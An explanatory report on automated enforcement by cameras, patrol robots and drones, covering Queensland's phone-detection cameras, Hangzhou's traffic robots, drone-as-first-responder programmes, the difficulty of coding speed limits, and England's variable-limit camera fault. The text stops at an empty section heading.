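# Automated enforcement by robots, drones and cameras without human review

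## What automated enforcement is and where people still decide

In automated enforcement, a machine detects a breach of a rule and then warns, penalises or physically stops the person, with little or no human decision in the individual case. Most people encounter it through traffic cameras. Transport departments, police forces and welfare agencies also use cameras on buses, patrol robots, drones, and software that compares sets of records. Most of these systems involve a person at some stage, but they differ in when that person becomes involved and how much they can still change.

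A driver in Queensland, Australia, who holds a phone at the wheel and passes a roadside camera may later receive a fine. The enforcement chain connecting the written rule to that fine has six steps: encode the rule, sense, classify, decide, act and hear the appeal.

### A camera fine from rule to appeal

Before cameras can be used to enforce the ban on using a hand-held phone while driving, engineers have to turn the law into something a computer can look for in a photograph, such as a flat rectangular object in a hand. The cameras then photograph drivers on the road. In 2024 Queensland's cameras covered twelve fixed lanes, and the state also had nine portable devices, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025).

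An image-recognition system owned and managed by a private vendor then classified the photographs. It made 208.4 million assessments that year. This is not a count of cars, because the same photograph can be used for both a phone check and a seatbelt check. The software filtered out 98.7 per cent as unlikely to show an offence. The other 2.7 million were flags, which are a machine's reports of possible breaches that no one has yet confirmed.

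People decided which photographs led to fines. A vendor employee looked at each flagged photograph, which software had cropped to hide irrelevant details, and passed on those that seemed to show an offence. About 137,000 reached the Queensland Revenue Office, where two people reviewed each one. The office issued 114,000 fines, including some it later withdrew.

The last step is the appeal, which happens only if the driver starts it. A recipient in Queensland can contest the notice in court. In WhichCar's *Drivers urged to challenge AI camera fines as accuracy concerns grow*, traffic lawyer Avinash Singh explained that an Australian driver must choose to go to court instead of paying, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the image shows a phone.

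Roughly 19 flags in 20 went no further than the vendor's staff, and the revenue office dropped about one in six of the cases that reached it, so one flag in 24 became a fine. These figures don't measure the software's error rate. The audit office says the large number of vendor checks lets people review more of the AI's assessments while its accuracy improves, and a reviewer may also reject a photograph just because it is unclear. Still, if every flag had automatically led to a fine, the programme would have issued more than twenty times as many.

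The software can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a flag on someone who did not break the rule. Singh says that cameras have flagged wallets, glasses cases and battery packs as phones, but he defends drivers for a living, so his cases are not a representative sample and can't show how often this happens. A false negative is a breach that the software misses, such as a phone held below the edge of the picture. Reviewers see only the flagged photographs, so they can catch false positives but not false negatives. False negatives are among the 205.7 million assessments that the software filtered out, and to find them someone would have to check a sample of the discarded images separately.

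In this report, human review means that a person with the power, time and information to reject the machine's finding checks the individual case before the finding takes effect. Dutch cities enforce parking with camera cars, and officers review the images, but the photograph may not show a disabled driver's permit on the dashboard. Jalopnik's *The Dutch Are Using AI To Ticket Cars* cites an estimate from the Dutch Data Protection Authority of about 500,000 unjustified fines a year. Officers reviewed those cases without the information they needed to decide them.

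### Three arrangements

In Queensland, a person decides each case before anything happens to the driver. Engineers call this keeping a human "in the loop". The Australian state of Victoria divides the work similarly. The contractor Jenoptik operates the camera trailers and manages the AI, while Victoria Police still decide whether to issue a fine, according to the Victorian Auditor-General's Office's *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers* (2026).

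In a looser arrangement, the machine proceeds unless a person intervenes, which engineers often describe as having a human "on the loop". Isaacs, Friedman and Heydari, in *Regulating Police Robots*, describe robots under "supervisory" control, where an operator sends the robot to a location, monitors its progress, and overrides it or sets a new objective when that seems necessary. This safeguard depends on the operator's attention and the time available. Joh (2016), in *Policing Police Robots*, pointed out that someone overseeing dozens of robots, each making split-second decisions, would have little chance to supervise any one of them closely and might at most be able to veto their decisions. She added that an operator who can't tell how the software reached its conclusion has little basis for rejecting it, a problem that more staff would not solve.

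In other systems, no person is involved until somebody appeals. The software finds a breach and issues the notice, and an official considers the case only if the recipient objects. This is cheap for the agency, but it shifts the work of finding mistakes to the recipients, and no official ever reviews the case of someone who simply pays.

Requiring human review does not guarantee that a system works well. In New York, a person reviews every ticket from the cameras on city buses, but *AI Cameras Mistakenly Issued 3,800 Parking Tickets* (Alaniz, 2024) reports that the system wrongly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles, nearly 900 of them legally parked. The transit authority said the cameras had the wrong programming for the routes they monitored. The reviewers, who came later in the process, did not stop the resulting tickets.

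### Why the steps differ within one system

An agency that wants people to decide on camera fines has a strong reason to let software classify the images and have staff review only the ones it flags. If a person needed ten seconds per image, Queensland's 208.4 million assessments would take about 579,000 hours, or a working year for some 320 people. The 2.7 million flagged images would take 7,500 hours, or a working year for about four people.

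Whether a person decides also depends on the kind of question. Agencies trust a certified instrument to measure whether a car exceeded 100 kilometres an hour, but no instrument measures whether a driver had a good reason to stop in a bus lane. In Britain this certification is called type approval, and it makes a device's readings easier to use as evidence in court. Enforcement depends on it. When the Home Office, the British interior ministry, revoked the approval of one model, 154 speed cameras went out of use, as Jervis (2026) reported in *154 speed cameras deactivated as drivers are wrongly fined*.

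Enforcement tasks also differ in how much harm a mistake does, since a city can refund a parking fine but cannot undo an electric shock or a death. AnBot, a Chinese security robot that Joh describes, patrols on its own but grabs a person or uses its "electrically charged riot control tool" only when a remote operator commands it. Isaacs and colleagues likewise note that an operator may steer a police robot by hand in some cases, supervise it in others, and leave it to patrol alone in still others. Calling such a machine "autonomous" is therefore not very informative without specifying the task.

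AnBot's shock tool is a less-lethal weapon, one intended to stop a person without killing them. Other examples are pepper spray, tear gas and baton rounds. Such weapons can still kill. Autonomous force is force for which the machine, not a person, selects the target and triggers the weapon. A robot that drives itself to the scene and then fires on an operator's command does not use autonomous force.

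### From film cameras to mobile machines

Early red-light and speed cameras, which spread from the 1960s onward, photographed a vehicle when a road sensor or radar detected a violation, and staff read the number plate from the picture. Software later took over the plate reading. Traffic Technology Today, a trade publication, reported in May 2026 that enforcement firms had used deep learning to read plates for more than a decade, and that the newer development was cameras that recognise what a driver is doing inside the vehicle. These cameras also cover many more rules at once. Hanoi installed 1,837 of them at 195 intersections in December 2025 to detect 28 categories of violation. Enforcement agencies also adopted mobile machines. Chula Vista in California began sending drones to emergency calls from the roof of its police headquarters in 2018, and American police forces, schools and universities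 later put wheeled robots on patrol. By 2026 about 1,500 American police agencies had drone programmes, according to a Los Angeles Police Department figure cited in Bindman's *Calif. officers attach magnet to drone, disarm suspect inside home*.

### Who detects, who decides and who acts

The table gives the usual division of work for six kinds of system. Individual schemes depart from it.

| System | Who detects | Who decides | Who acts |
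|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed traffic cameras | A sensor or image-recognition software | Police or revenue officials in the Australian schemes; the extent of the check varies elsewhere | The agency, by sending a fine |
| Bus-mounted cameras | Camera and software on the bus | A human reviewer, working from the images | The city, by sending a ticket |
| Patrol robots | The robot's cameras and software | The software for a warning; an officer for a fine or an arrest | The robot plays the warning; officers do the rest |
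| Police drones | Usually a person watching the video, sometimes with plate-reading software | The pilot and the officers on the call | Officers on the ground |
| Armed drones | An operator, through the drone's camera | The operator | The drone's weapon, on the operator's command |
| Automated benefit or debt decisions | Software that compares records | The software in the most automated schemes; an official in others | The agency's system, by sending a notice or changing a payment |

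Police drones are the easiest of these to misjudge, because they are conspicuous but play a small part in the decision. In Everett, Washington, a drone reached a street where a man was pointing what looked like a gun at passing cars. Its video let police see that the object was a lighter before the first officer arrived, according to KIRO 7's *Everett police say ‘Drone as First Responder’ program is helping protect community*. Police interpreted the video themselves and decided how to approach the man.

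### Where no person decides today

Decisions that take effect without human review mainly involve fines, debts and warnings, and warnings are the clearest case. Since May 2026, the Chinese city of Hangzhou has used fifteen traffic robots that spot violations and issue warnings without remote control, according to Daily Maverick's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026). Human officers still handle enforcement beyond a warning, as Popa reported in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* (2026). The best-known example involving debts is Australia's Robodebt scheme, now abandoned, which sent welfare recipients demands that software had calculated from averaged income data.

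In Queensland, Victoria, New York and the Dutch cities, a person reviews each flagged case before a penalty is issued, though the quality of that review may vary. It is unclear whether every notice in Greece gets such a check. Ta Nea's *Τα πρώτα προβλήματα με τις κλήσεις από τις «έξυπνες» κάμερες* (2026) reports that eight pilot cameras there had produced 1,219 fines by the middle of May 2026, of which the authorities were re-examining 17. Police sources told the newspaper that many cases need a human check, and that it is not rare for traffic police to watch the video again and find that the apparent offence was not one. One driver, facing a 350-euro fine and a month without his licence, objected that he had been wearing his seatbelt and that two thirds of the photograph was too dark to show it.

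The industry expects people to do less of the work. Traffic Technology Today predicts roadside units that capture a dozen or more types of offence and feed an automated prosecution pipeline, with human review "as a safeguard rather than a bottleneck". This is a trade publication's forecast, but it is consistent with the fact that more recorded offences would take more people to review.

In the reported cases where police robots used force, people triggered it. In July 2016, police in Dallas attached a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot and used it to kill Micah Johnson, who had shot and killed five officers. Joh identifies this as the first time American police deliberately used a robot armed with deadly force. Officers controlled the robot remotely, and it could not make decisions on its own. Isaacs and colleagues, whose survey runs to 2023, found that police had rarely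 used robots to deploy force. They also report that Axon, the maker of the Taser, announced Taser-armed drones and then paused the work.

In a more recent case, shown in a video that the Sacramento County Sheriff's Office posted in June 2026, an officer wearing goggles pilots a drone through a cluttered house, and a magnet on the drone pulls a knife from the hand of a man hiding in the garage. Bindman reports that officials called it a nationwide first. The drone physically disarmed the man, though it was hardly used as a weapon, and here too a person flew it throughout.

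The list of cases is short, and it would not include an agency that had used an armed robot without publicity. The technology also does not guarantee that the pattern will last. Joh noted in 2016 that the American military's insistence on human involvement in lethal action came from policy, not from technological limits, and the same is true of a police robot that waits for its operator's command.

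## Robots and drones that patrol, watch and warn

A patrol robot films people in the street much as a roadside camera does, but it also plays a spoken warning while the person is still there. Hangzhou, in eastern China, put fifteen traffic robots on duty on 1 May 2026. They can warn people but cannot fine or arrest them. Software has taken over some of the launching and steering of American police drones.

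### How the Hangzhou robots work

The local company SUPCON Information makes the robot, a model called the T2. It is 1.88 metres tall, weighs 98 kilograms and rolls on wheels. Its jointed arms make a traffic officer's standard gestures in time with the traffic lights.

Cao Hui, who heads SUPCON's centre for unmanned systems, told Reuters in August 2026 that the robots move between pre-set positions at a junction from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. Police teams can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform, but nobody approves each warning. Traffic police officials told LaPresse (2026) that at first a robot could watch only one direction and missed what happened elsewhere at the junction. An upgrade in September 2026 lets it turn on the spot. 骆 and 李 (2026), in *劝导交通违法23万余次 这位“交警”又有新技能*, report that it can now also plan its own path, stop for obstacles and obey the signals at crossings. It can also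 spend longer at posts where traffic is more disorderly. The police are still phasing in fully autonomous patrols.

Cameras and radar scan the junction, and an onboard computer checks the images for riders without helmets, e-bikes carrying passengers, vehicles stopped over a marked line and pedestrians crossing against the signal. United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese outlet, also lists pedestrians who linger in the traffic lanes. Strong sunlight, rain and extreme temperatures can affect the sensors.

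Most of these breaches are fairly easy to define from a picture: a rider has a helmet on or doesn't, and a wheel is past the line or behind it. Many events in police work are harder to define. For *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) worked with five American police officers to list 38 events that a patrol robot's camera might capture. One category is "suspicious or unusual behavior", which can't be reduced to something as simple as the position of a wheel. The researchers filmed 20 patrols with actors and built a tool in which an AI model searches the video for these events. The tool scored 15 per cent better than Google's older Gemini 2.0 model on a measure that penalises both missed events and false alarms. Nine public safety professionals who assessed the tool expected it to save them work, but they worried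 about false alarms and privacy. The tool has an easier job than the Hangzhou robot in one respect, because it reports to an officer, who can ignore a mistaken alert before anyone in the street hears about it.

When the Hangzhou software finds a match, the robot plays a warning through a directional speaker, addressing the person by their clothing. *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (People's Daily Online, 2026) quotes a warning to "the gentleman in black", whose vehicle had passed the stop line. The rider moved back at once. The software can also respond when someone complies, at least in a rehearsed scene. At a demonstration in Beijing in July, a presenter pretended to cross on red (Zhejiang Online, 2026). The robot made the stop gesture and played a warning, and when he stepped back, it gave a thumbs-up and played a thank-you.

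If a person ignores three reminders, the system stores a record of the apparent breach and sends it to the traffic police's early warning centre, where, according to Popa, a human decides what happens next. The three-reminder rule suits someone who has stopped over a line to wait for the light. But a rider without a helmet may pass through the junction before the second reminder, and it is unclear whether the system keeps any record of that person.

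### The published results

Almost everything known about the robots' performance comes from organisations with an interest in their success.

| Reported in 2026 | Claim | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| June | More than 25,000 warnings in 647.7 hours of service | People's Daily Online, which names no supplier |
| August | More than 170,000 warnings | SUPCON, to Reuters |
| August | Monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines down by more than 40 per cent | SUPCON, to Reuters |
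| August | More than 95 per cent accuracy in recognising breaches | SUPCON, to Reuters |
| September | More than 230,000 warnings and 11,000 services to the public, such as directions | Hangzhou traffic police, in LaPresse |
| September | Pressure on officers at key junctions down by 30 to 50 per cent at peak times | LaPresse and 骆 and 李, who name no supplier for it |

Reuters could not independently verify the company's figures, and the Hangzhou traffic police did not answer its request for comment. The police total in September is consistent with SUPCON's August total, but it is not an outside check, because a police IT officer was a key member of the team that developed the robot.

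The counts also grew at an odd pace. Judging roughly by the publication dates, the squad issued about 440 warnings a day up to late June and then about 2,600 a day until 20 August, with the same fifteen robots. The 647.7 hours in the June figures may partly explain the jump. That is about 43 hours per robot, or less than five full working days in eight weeks, so either the robots were off duty for most of that time or the June count covered only part of their work. From 20 August to mid-September, the squad issued about 2,300 warnings a day. If every robot worked nine hours a day, each would have addressed about 150 people a day, or one every three and a half minutes.

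The number of warnings measures the robots' activity, so the claimed fall of more than 40 per cent in breaches matters more. As reported, that figure has no baseline period and no comparison with junctions that had no robot. It is also unclear who counted the breaches. If the robots did, a change in their hours or in the area they covered would change the count. Riders may also put on a helmet for the junction with the robot and take it off at the next one, in which case the effect would be real but small. Cao says the aim is to replace punishment with a timely reminder before the behaviour becomes a habit. Testing whether the reminders change habits would require counting helmets at places the robots don't watch.

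The claimed accuracy of 95 per cent is also not enough to work out what share of warnings went to people who had broken no rule.

None of this has slowed the rollout. Xinhua (2026) reported that Hangzhou had one robot at the end of 2025 and fifteen by May. By August SUPCON counted nearly 50 across about eight cities in three provinces, and it expected almost 200 by the end of the year. 赵 and 何 (2026) report in *交警机器人在20多个城市上岗，现场看它如何指挥交通* that traffic robots are working in more than 20 Chinese cities, presumably including other manufacturers' machines. The article mentions dealing with badly parked vehicles and crowd control as future tasks.

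Another manufacturer, DEEP Robotics, supplied a humanoid robot for the Hangzhou Marathon on 1 November 2026. It patrolled four locations on predetermined routes and could detect pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles cutting in, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots join traffic police at China’s Hangzhou Marathon* (2026). A company representative said that marathons suit robots because the work is repetitive and concentrated in a short time. Marathons also already have many human officers on the street.

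### Earlier patrol robots

During the Covid-19 lockdowns of 2020, most of the machines that addressed the public served as remote-controlled loudspeakers. Chinese officials spoke through drones to people who were out without masks. In Tunis, police used wheeled robots to ask people why they had left home. Singapore's parks agency sent Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, through a park to play a recorded message about keeping a safe distance. The message was for everyone within earshot, so there was no need for software to detect people standing too close together.

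Singapore automated more of the work in September 2021, when two wheeled robots named Xavier patrolled the centre of Toa Payoh, a public housing town, for three weeks. Software looked for smoking in prohibited areas, illegal street selling, improperly parked bicycles and gatherings larger than the Covid rules allowed. When it detected one of these, the robot alerted a control centre and could display a message to the public. The Hangzhou robots, which came five years later, work in a similar way, but they also warn individuals and have a rule about when to involve the police.

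New York's subway robot did less than either. In September 2023 the police department began a trial of the K5, a wheeled camera robot from the American company Knightscope, at the Times Square station. It recorded video and had a button passengers could press for help. Officers had to accompany it, so it could hardly relieve a shortage of officers. By February 2024 the city had withdrawn it. Zhou and colleagues report that the department retired the K5 after two months of use because it had limited effect and added to the operational burden. The saving claimed in Hangzhou would be a better result if an outside evaluator could confirm it.

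### Drones sent to emergency calls

In a drone-as-first-responder programme, police keep drones at fixed sites around a city and send them to emergency calls, often ahead of the patrol car. According to *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from CJTTEC, an American centre that evaluates criminal justice technology, staff usually review incoming calls, choose the ones where a drone would help, launch one, watch its video and bring it back.

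In most programmes a person decides whether to launch the drone. At the Brookhaven police department in Georgia, an operator listens to the emergency call live and runs through a mental checklist, which includes the type of call and whether the drone can give officers a useful view before they arrive. The operator then asks a pilot on a rooftop to launch. The programme handled more than 1,700 calls in 2024, and the drone arrived first at 72 per cent of them, with an average response time of 70 seconds.

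Some drones can launch without a person deciding to send them. A gunshot sensor can trigger a drone to take off and fly to the location by itself. Miami Beach police are testing a system for officers who call for backup during a traffic stop. The officer's body camera broadcasts its position, and the drone launches and flies there without a pilot at the controls. Most of the department's flights are still manual, partly because the city is so densely built.

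However the drone reaches the scene, trained analysts or remote operators watch the live video and report what they see to dispatchers and officers. These programmes therefore automate the flight more readily than the assessment of what the video shows. In Hangzhou the software does both, but only for a handful of traffic offences. A similar list of visible offences would be of little use for emergency calls, which might concern a fight, a break-in or a man holding something that could be a gun.

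Aviation rules long limited these flights. The default American rules require the pilot or an observer to keep the drone in sight, which typically restricts it to 1 to 1.5 miles from the launch site. With a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it may cover 3 miles or more. Doubling the radius from 1.5 to 3 miles quadruples the area one site can serve. Waivers often took several months to obtain until the FAA simplified the process in April 2025. It now approves most applications within a week.

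CJTTEC estimates that several dozen programmes have followed, run by a small share of the American police agencies that fly drones, but says nobody knows the exact number. With approvals that quick, the estimate may soon be out of date.

Faster arrival does not necessarily mean that police solve more crimes. The police oversight board in Berkeley, California, asked a law centre at the city's university to review a proposed drone programme, and Maftah (2026) advised against it in *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations*. As one of her arguments, she compared how fast San Francisco's clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that police resolve, were rising before and after police there began using drones. The yearly improvement grew by an average of 0.6 percentage points for robbery, assault and burglary, where police used drones heavily, and by 5.9 points for rape, arson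 and larceny, where they used few or none.

Nearly all of the second figure comes from arson, a volatile category in which the clearance rate jumped from 9.2 to 27.1 per cent. Without arson, the comparison group's average falls to minus 0.9 points and the drone group comes out slightly ahead. Maftah notes this and calls the comparison descriptive, not causal. It doesn't show whether drones raise or lower clearance rates, which is awkward for a department that wants to justify a programme costing about $277,000 a year by its results.

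She also found that San Francisco flew 78 per cent of its drone missions for property crimes and sent drones to public events such as Pride. A city that approves a drone programme for emergencies can later use the same aircraft for less serious matters.

### Fines based on drone footage

Illegal fireworks are one of those lesser matters, and drones are well suited to them because a patrol car rarely arrives in time to see them lit and a fence may hide the yard from the street. Around the Fourth of July in 2025, Sacramento used drones to find properties where people were launching fireworks, then issued fines. City officials used the drones' video and location information to decide whether there was a violation and whom to cite.

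Californian cities can do this partly because many of them make the owner or host of a property liable for illegal fireworks set off there. An official has to establish the address but doesn't have to identify whoever lit them. Camera enforcement on the roads often works in a similar way, with the fine going first to the car's registered keeper.

Spain has used drone video against drivers since 2019, for offences such as holding a phone at the wheel. Here too, a crew operates the aircraft and its camera, and officials handle the penalty. In both places, the drone replaces the officer's vantage point, but an officer still makes the decision.

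### From a warning to a fine

A patrol robot can warn a pedestrian by addressing him as "the gentleman in black", but before it could fine him, its operators would have to match his image to a name. E-bikes in Chinese cities carry number plates, which a camera can read if the angle is right. Pedestrians have no plates, so operators would have to send an officer or use face recognition, which several Chinese cities have tried on jaywalkers since 2017.

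Robots would also have to produce better evidence. A fixed camera always records the stop line from the same position, so technicians can check its view once and recheck it at intervals. A robot that rolls from post to post and turns on the spot would need to record exactly where it stood, and its images would have to show the vehicle's wheel, the line and the signal together. The Hangzhou robots already meet part of this need by synchronising with the traffic lights to within milliseconds.

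Mistakes would also matter more if the warnings were fines. A rider who hears an undeserved warning loses a few seconds and may be embarrassed. If a hypothetical 1% of the 230,000 warnings were wrong, issuing them as fines would produce 2,300 mistaken fines, and somebody would have to notice each error, gather evidence and object.

Popa notes that Chinese policing law gives coercive powers to officers, not equipment. China's Administrative Penalty Law, revised in 2021, lets agencies use electronic monitoring as evidence, but it requires them to publish the devices' locations and to check each record before relying on it. A robot that chooses its own location does not fit the first requirement well, and a fine that no official had checked would be hard to reconcile with the second.

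Other countries would add conditions about data. In May 2020 France's highest administrative court ordered the Paris police to stop using drones to monitor the lockdown, because the cameras could identify people and the law did not adequately regulate the use of that data. Zhang Guibing, an executive at AiMOGA, a Chinese robot maker that hopes to sell police robots abroad, told Reuters that the robots would need certification and would have to comply with data-protection rules and work with each country's police computer systems. He expects that to be more complicated than exporting a car.

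A fine that a person approves is much closer to happening. The Hangzhou system already sends the police a file on anyone who ignores three reminders, and riding an e-bike without a helmet is an offence there. If the file identified the rider and met the rules of evidence, an official at the early warning centre could use it to start a penalty case, and the robot would need no new powers.

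## How a legal rule becomes program code

The Hangzhou robots report a person after three ignored reminders. Somebody had to choose that number, and to decide how long the robot waits between reminders and whether the count restarts when a rider leaves the junction and comes back an hour later. Every automated scheme contains decisions of this kind, and engineers often make them because the law leaves the point open. Even enforcing a speed limit requires quite a few, although the limit and the car's speed are both numbers.

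### What a speed limit leaves open

Speed-measuring devices are slightly inaccurate, so a program needs to allow some tolerance above the limit before it flags a car. If the tolerance is too small, the program will flag drivers who were within the limit, but a large tolerance means the agency has in effect raised the limit.

Rounding also matters, because many penalty scales go up in steps. In South Australia, a driver who is 1 to 9 km/h over the limit pays 215 Australian dollars, and one who is 10 to 19 km/h over pays 484, according to *Hủy hơn 8.000 vé phạt nguội vì sai quy trình vận hành*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong. If a device measures a car at 9.6 km/h over, a program that drops the decimals sets the fine at 215 dollars, while one that rounds to the nearest whole number sets it at 484.

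A roadside camera usually measures a car once, at one spot. A device inside the car can measure its speed continually, and then the programmer has to decide whether a long stretch of speeding is one offence or several. Take an invented drive of one minute on a road with a limit of 50 km/h, with a reading every five seconds:

| Seconds | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
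| Speed in km/h | 48 | 51 | 53 | 54 | 52 | 49 | 48 | 51 | 54 | 55 | 53 | 49 |

The driver goes slightly over the limit twice and never exceeds it by more than 5 km/h. The number of tickets depends on how the programmer reads the rule:

| Reading of the rule | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading above 50 is an offence | 8 |
| The same, but the device takes a reading every second | 40 |
| Each unbroken stretch above 50 is one offence | 2 |
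| One drive can contain only one offence | 1 |
| The average speed over the minute must not exceed 50 | 1 |
| A driver commits an offence at 10 per cent or more above the limit | 1 |
| A driver commits an offence at more than 10 per cent above the limit | 0 |
| Every reading above 50 is an offence, but the device takes a reading only every 30 seconds | 0 |

The figure of 40 assumes that the speed changed steadily between the readings. Forty tickets for a minute of mild speeding is absurd, but the words "do not exceed 50 km/h" don't rule it out. To get a sensible result, a programmer has to add something that the rule does not contain.

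Even the row for "10 per cent or more" can produce an error. Computers store 1.1 as a binary approximation, and in many programming languages 50 times 1.1 gives slightly more than 55. A program that compares the driver's speed of 55 with that result would not issue a ticket, although its author meant it to. A test at exactly 55 would expose the mistake, which tests at 45 and 65 would miss.

Exceptions are harder to code than tolerances. An ambulance on an emergency call may exceed the limit, so the program could ignore the number plates of all ambulances, but it would then also ignore an ambulance speeding back to its station empty. Checking each flagged ambulance against the dispatcher's records would solve this, but would require connecting the camera system to another database. For a private driver who is rushing someone to hospital, or who speeds up to get out of a lorry's way, there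 may be no record to check. The programmer can only leave such exceptions out and rely on drivers to appeal.

Speeding should be one of the easiest offences to code. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on Oxford's Uehiro ethics blog, points out that for strict liability offences a prosecutor doesn't have to prove what the accused knew or intended. The programmer can therefore ignore the driver's state of mind, but still has to account for exemptions, such as those for ambulances. Whether an agency should punish every breach its sensors can record is a separate question.

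### Fifty-two programmers and one commute

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti tested how differently programmers would code the same speed limit. Hartzog and Conti presented the paper at a Stanford Law School conference in April 2013, as Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) recounts. The researchers fitted a car with a sensor, recorded its speed over an hour-long commute, and gave 52 programmers the speeds and the speed limits. Each programmer worked alone and wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets.

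The researchers asked one group of programmers to apply the letter of the law and another to apply its intent. A third group worked from a detailed specification that had gone through legal review.

For the same drive, the programs issued anywhere from no tickets to a separate ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. An hour of driving can produce hundreds of such readings, so a program using the strictest interpretation could charge one commuter with hundreds of offences. The specification made the programmers' results more similar, but they still differed. Hartzog, a law professor, told Ars Technica that turning a simple law into code was "significantly more complicated than one thought" (*Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"*, 2013).

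The programmers all had the same data, so their results differed because they read the rule differently or made mistakes in their code. The range of results alone doesn't show how much each contributed. This matters most for the group with the specification, because better legal drafting would reduce misreadings but not bugs.

The experiment was small, with one car, one drive and one type of offence. The 52 programmers were split into three groups of about 17, too few to measure precisely how much a specification helps. They also had no lawyer to ask and no employer who would test the code before using it. An agency would probably notice a program that sent one commuter hundreds of tickets in a morning, so the mistakes that remain after its testing are likely to appear only in unusual circumstances. The experiment shows that programmers given a clear rule and good data can still produce different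 results, but it doesn't estimate how often working systems apply a rule wrongly.

England's motorway cameras had a fault of this sort. It also involved the speed limit itself, which the 52 programmers were given. On some English roads the limit changes with the traffic, so the camera has to get the current limit.

### The sign and the camera

National Highways, the government-owned company that runs England's motorways and major A roads, uses electronic signs to show variable speed limits. Motori Magazine's *Autovelox Inghilterra* describes the two systems involved. A traffic-management system called MIDAS changes the limits automatically. HADECS3X, a camera system from Verra Mobility, detects speeding cars and needs the limit set by MIDAS to do so.

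Tests showed that the HADECS3X speed camera needed about 17.33 seconds to register a change in the speed limit correctly. If the limit changed and quickly changed back, the camera could still be using an outdated value. Auto Express' *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* calls the 17.33 seconds a "programmed delay", which suggests that it was deliberate.

The Independent's *Speed camera error could see thousands of convictions scrapped*, from January 2026, had put the delay at around ten seconds. *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!*, by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, links the fault to a ten-second grace period meant to stop the cameras from activating just after a limit changes. The published accounts don't explain the difference, but the ten seconds may be the intended grace period and the 17.33 seconds the lag that testers later found.

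When a speed limit falls, it is reasonable for the camera to keep using the old, higher limit briefly so that drivers have time to slow down. A car at 60 mph covers about 270 metres in ten seconds, so its driver may have passed the last point at which the new limit was readable. When the limit rises, the same delay can penalise drivers who obey the new limit, because the camera is still using the old, lower one.

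In a simplified case, the speed limit on a sign drops from 60 mph to 40 and returns to 60 ten seconds later. The camera runs 17.33 seconds behind the sign, and every car passes at 55 mph.

| Seconds after the drop | Sign shows | Camera applies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 60 | No flag, although the car is over the new limit |
| 12 | 60 | 60 | No flag, correctly |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | Flag on a driver who is within the limit |
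| 30 | 60 | 60 | No flag, correctly |

The real software may handle repeated changes differently, but the pattern fits the findings of the official review led by Tracey Westall. The review found that the wrong activations resulted from rapid changes in the limit, according to Primary Ignition's *Westall review finds 154 National Highways cameras in 22 police areas* (2026). A programmer could keep the grace period and avoid the wrong flag by making the camera apply the highest limit the sign had shown in the previous ten seconds. Drivers would then have time to slow down after the limit dropped, and a higher limit would apply immediately.

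Simon Lightwood, the minister who first reported the fault to Parliament, described two kinds of mistake in his December 2025 statement, *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*. The cameras caught some drivers after the limit had already changed, and others before they had enough time to respond to a change. A lagging camera explains the first kind, but the second looks more like a failure of the grace period itself. Lightwood did not say how many drivers fell into each group.

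National Highways identified about 2,650 wrong activations between 2021 and 2025, or roughly one in 2,260 of the about 6 million activations on the affected cameras. Not every activation leads to a penalty, so the police wrongly penalised a smaller number of drivers. But the fault could affect only cars that passed shortly after the speed limit changed, so their risk must have been much higher than one in 2,260.

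Ministers have also stressed that the affected cameras cover only 0.2 per cent of England's roads. Chris Ames, who writes the blog Transport Insights, objects to this figure in *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (2026), because motorways and major A roads make up only about 2.4 per cent of the road network. The objection is fair, because most English roads have no variable limit that a camera could enforce wrongly, and including them makes the fault look rarer than it was for the drivers exposed to it. The affected stretches made up 10 per cent of National Highways' own network.

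### How the fault came to light

A motorist's dashcam footage showed a mismatch between the traffic-management system and the camera, and the police had wrongly sent a notice of intended prosecution. Avon and Somerset Constabulary alerted National Highways to a possible problem with an offence on the M5 on 25 January 2025. Westall writes that without the footage the fault could have stayed undetected.

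National Highways told the Department for Transport about the M5 problem on 10 September. Ministers learned on 13 October that the fault was national. Four days later, 265 days after the first alert, the company told its supplier to stop passing variable-limit data to the police. If the wrong activations came at a steady rate, about 400 happened in that time.

The transport secretary appointed Westall to find out why this took so long. She is a non-executive director of the Department for Transport, according to the department's terms of reference, *Independent review on the National Highways (NH) speeding enforcement issue*, so she came from outside the company but not the ministry that oversees it. Her report nevertheless lists ten missed opportunities between the first report and the public announcement in December 2025. The causes she names include incorrect assumptions about the scale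 of the problem and a "limited strategic understanding of technology". She also found that senior leaders had been slow to take ownership. Ames quotes a Daily Mail report that ministers had held the review since July 2026 when they published it on 17 November.

As a precaution, the National Police Chiefs' Council told the affected forces to cancel all cases in progress, whether or not the fault had played any part. Forces cancelled tens of thousands of people's places on speed awareness courses and dropped thousands of fixed penalties and prosecutions. Most of these drivers had probably been speeding. The fault had caused about 2,650 wrong activations in more than four years, and the response ended cases against several times as many people within months.

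The government promised to refund the fines and remove the penalty points of drivers whom the police had wrongly penalised. Lord Hendy, a transport minister, indicated that these drivers might also recover other losses, such as higher insurance premiums, if they could prove them. *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, the official guidance from December 2025, told drivers to wait for the police to contact them. This spares drivers from having to find out whether the fault affected them, but it depends on National Highways identifying the right cases and on the police having a current address. By November 2026 the government said it had offered redress to everyone it had been able to identify and contact, so it may have missed some affected drivers.

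### The loss of type approval

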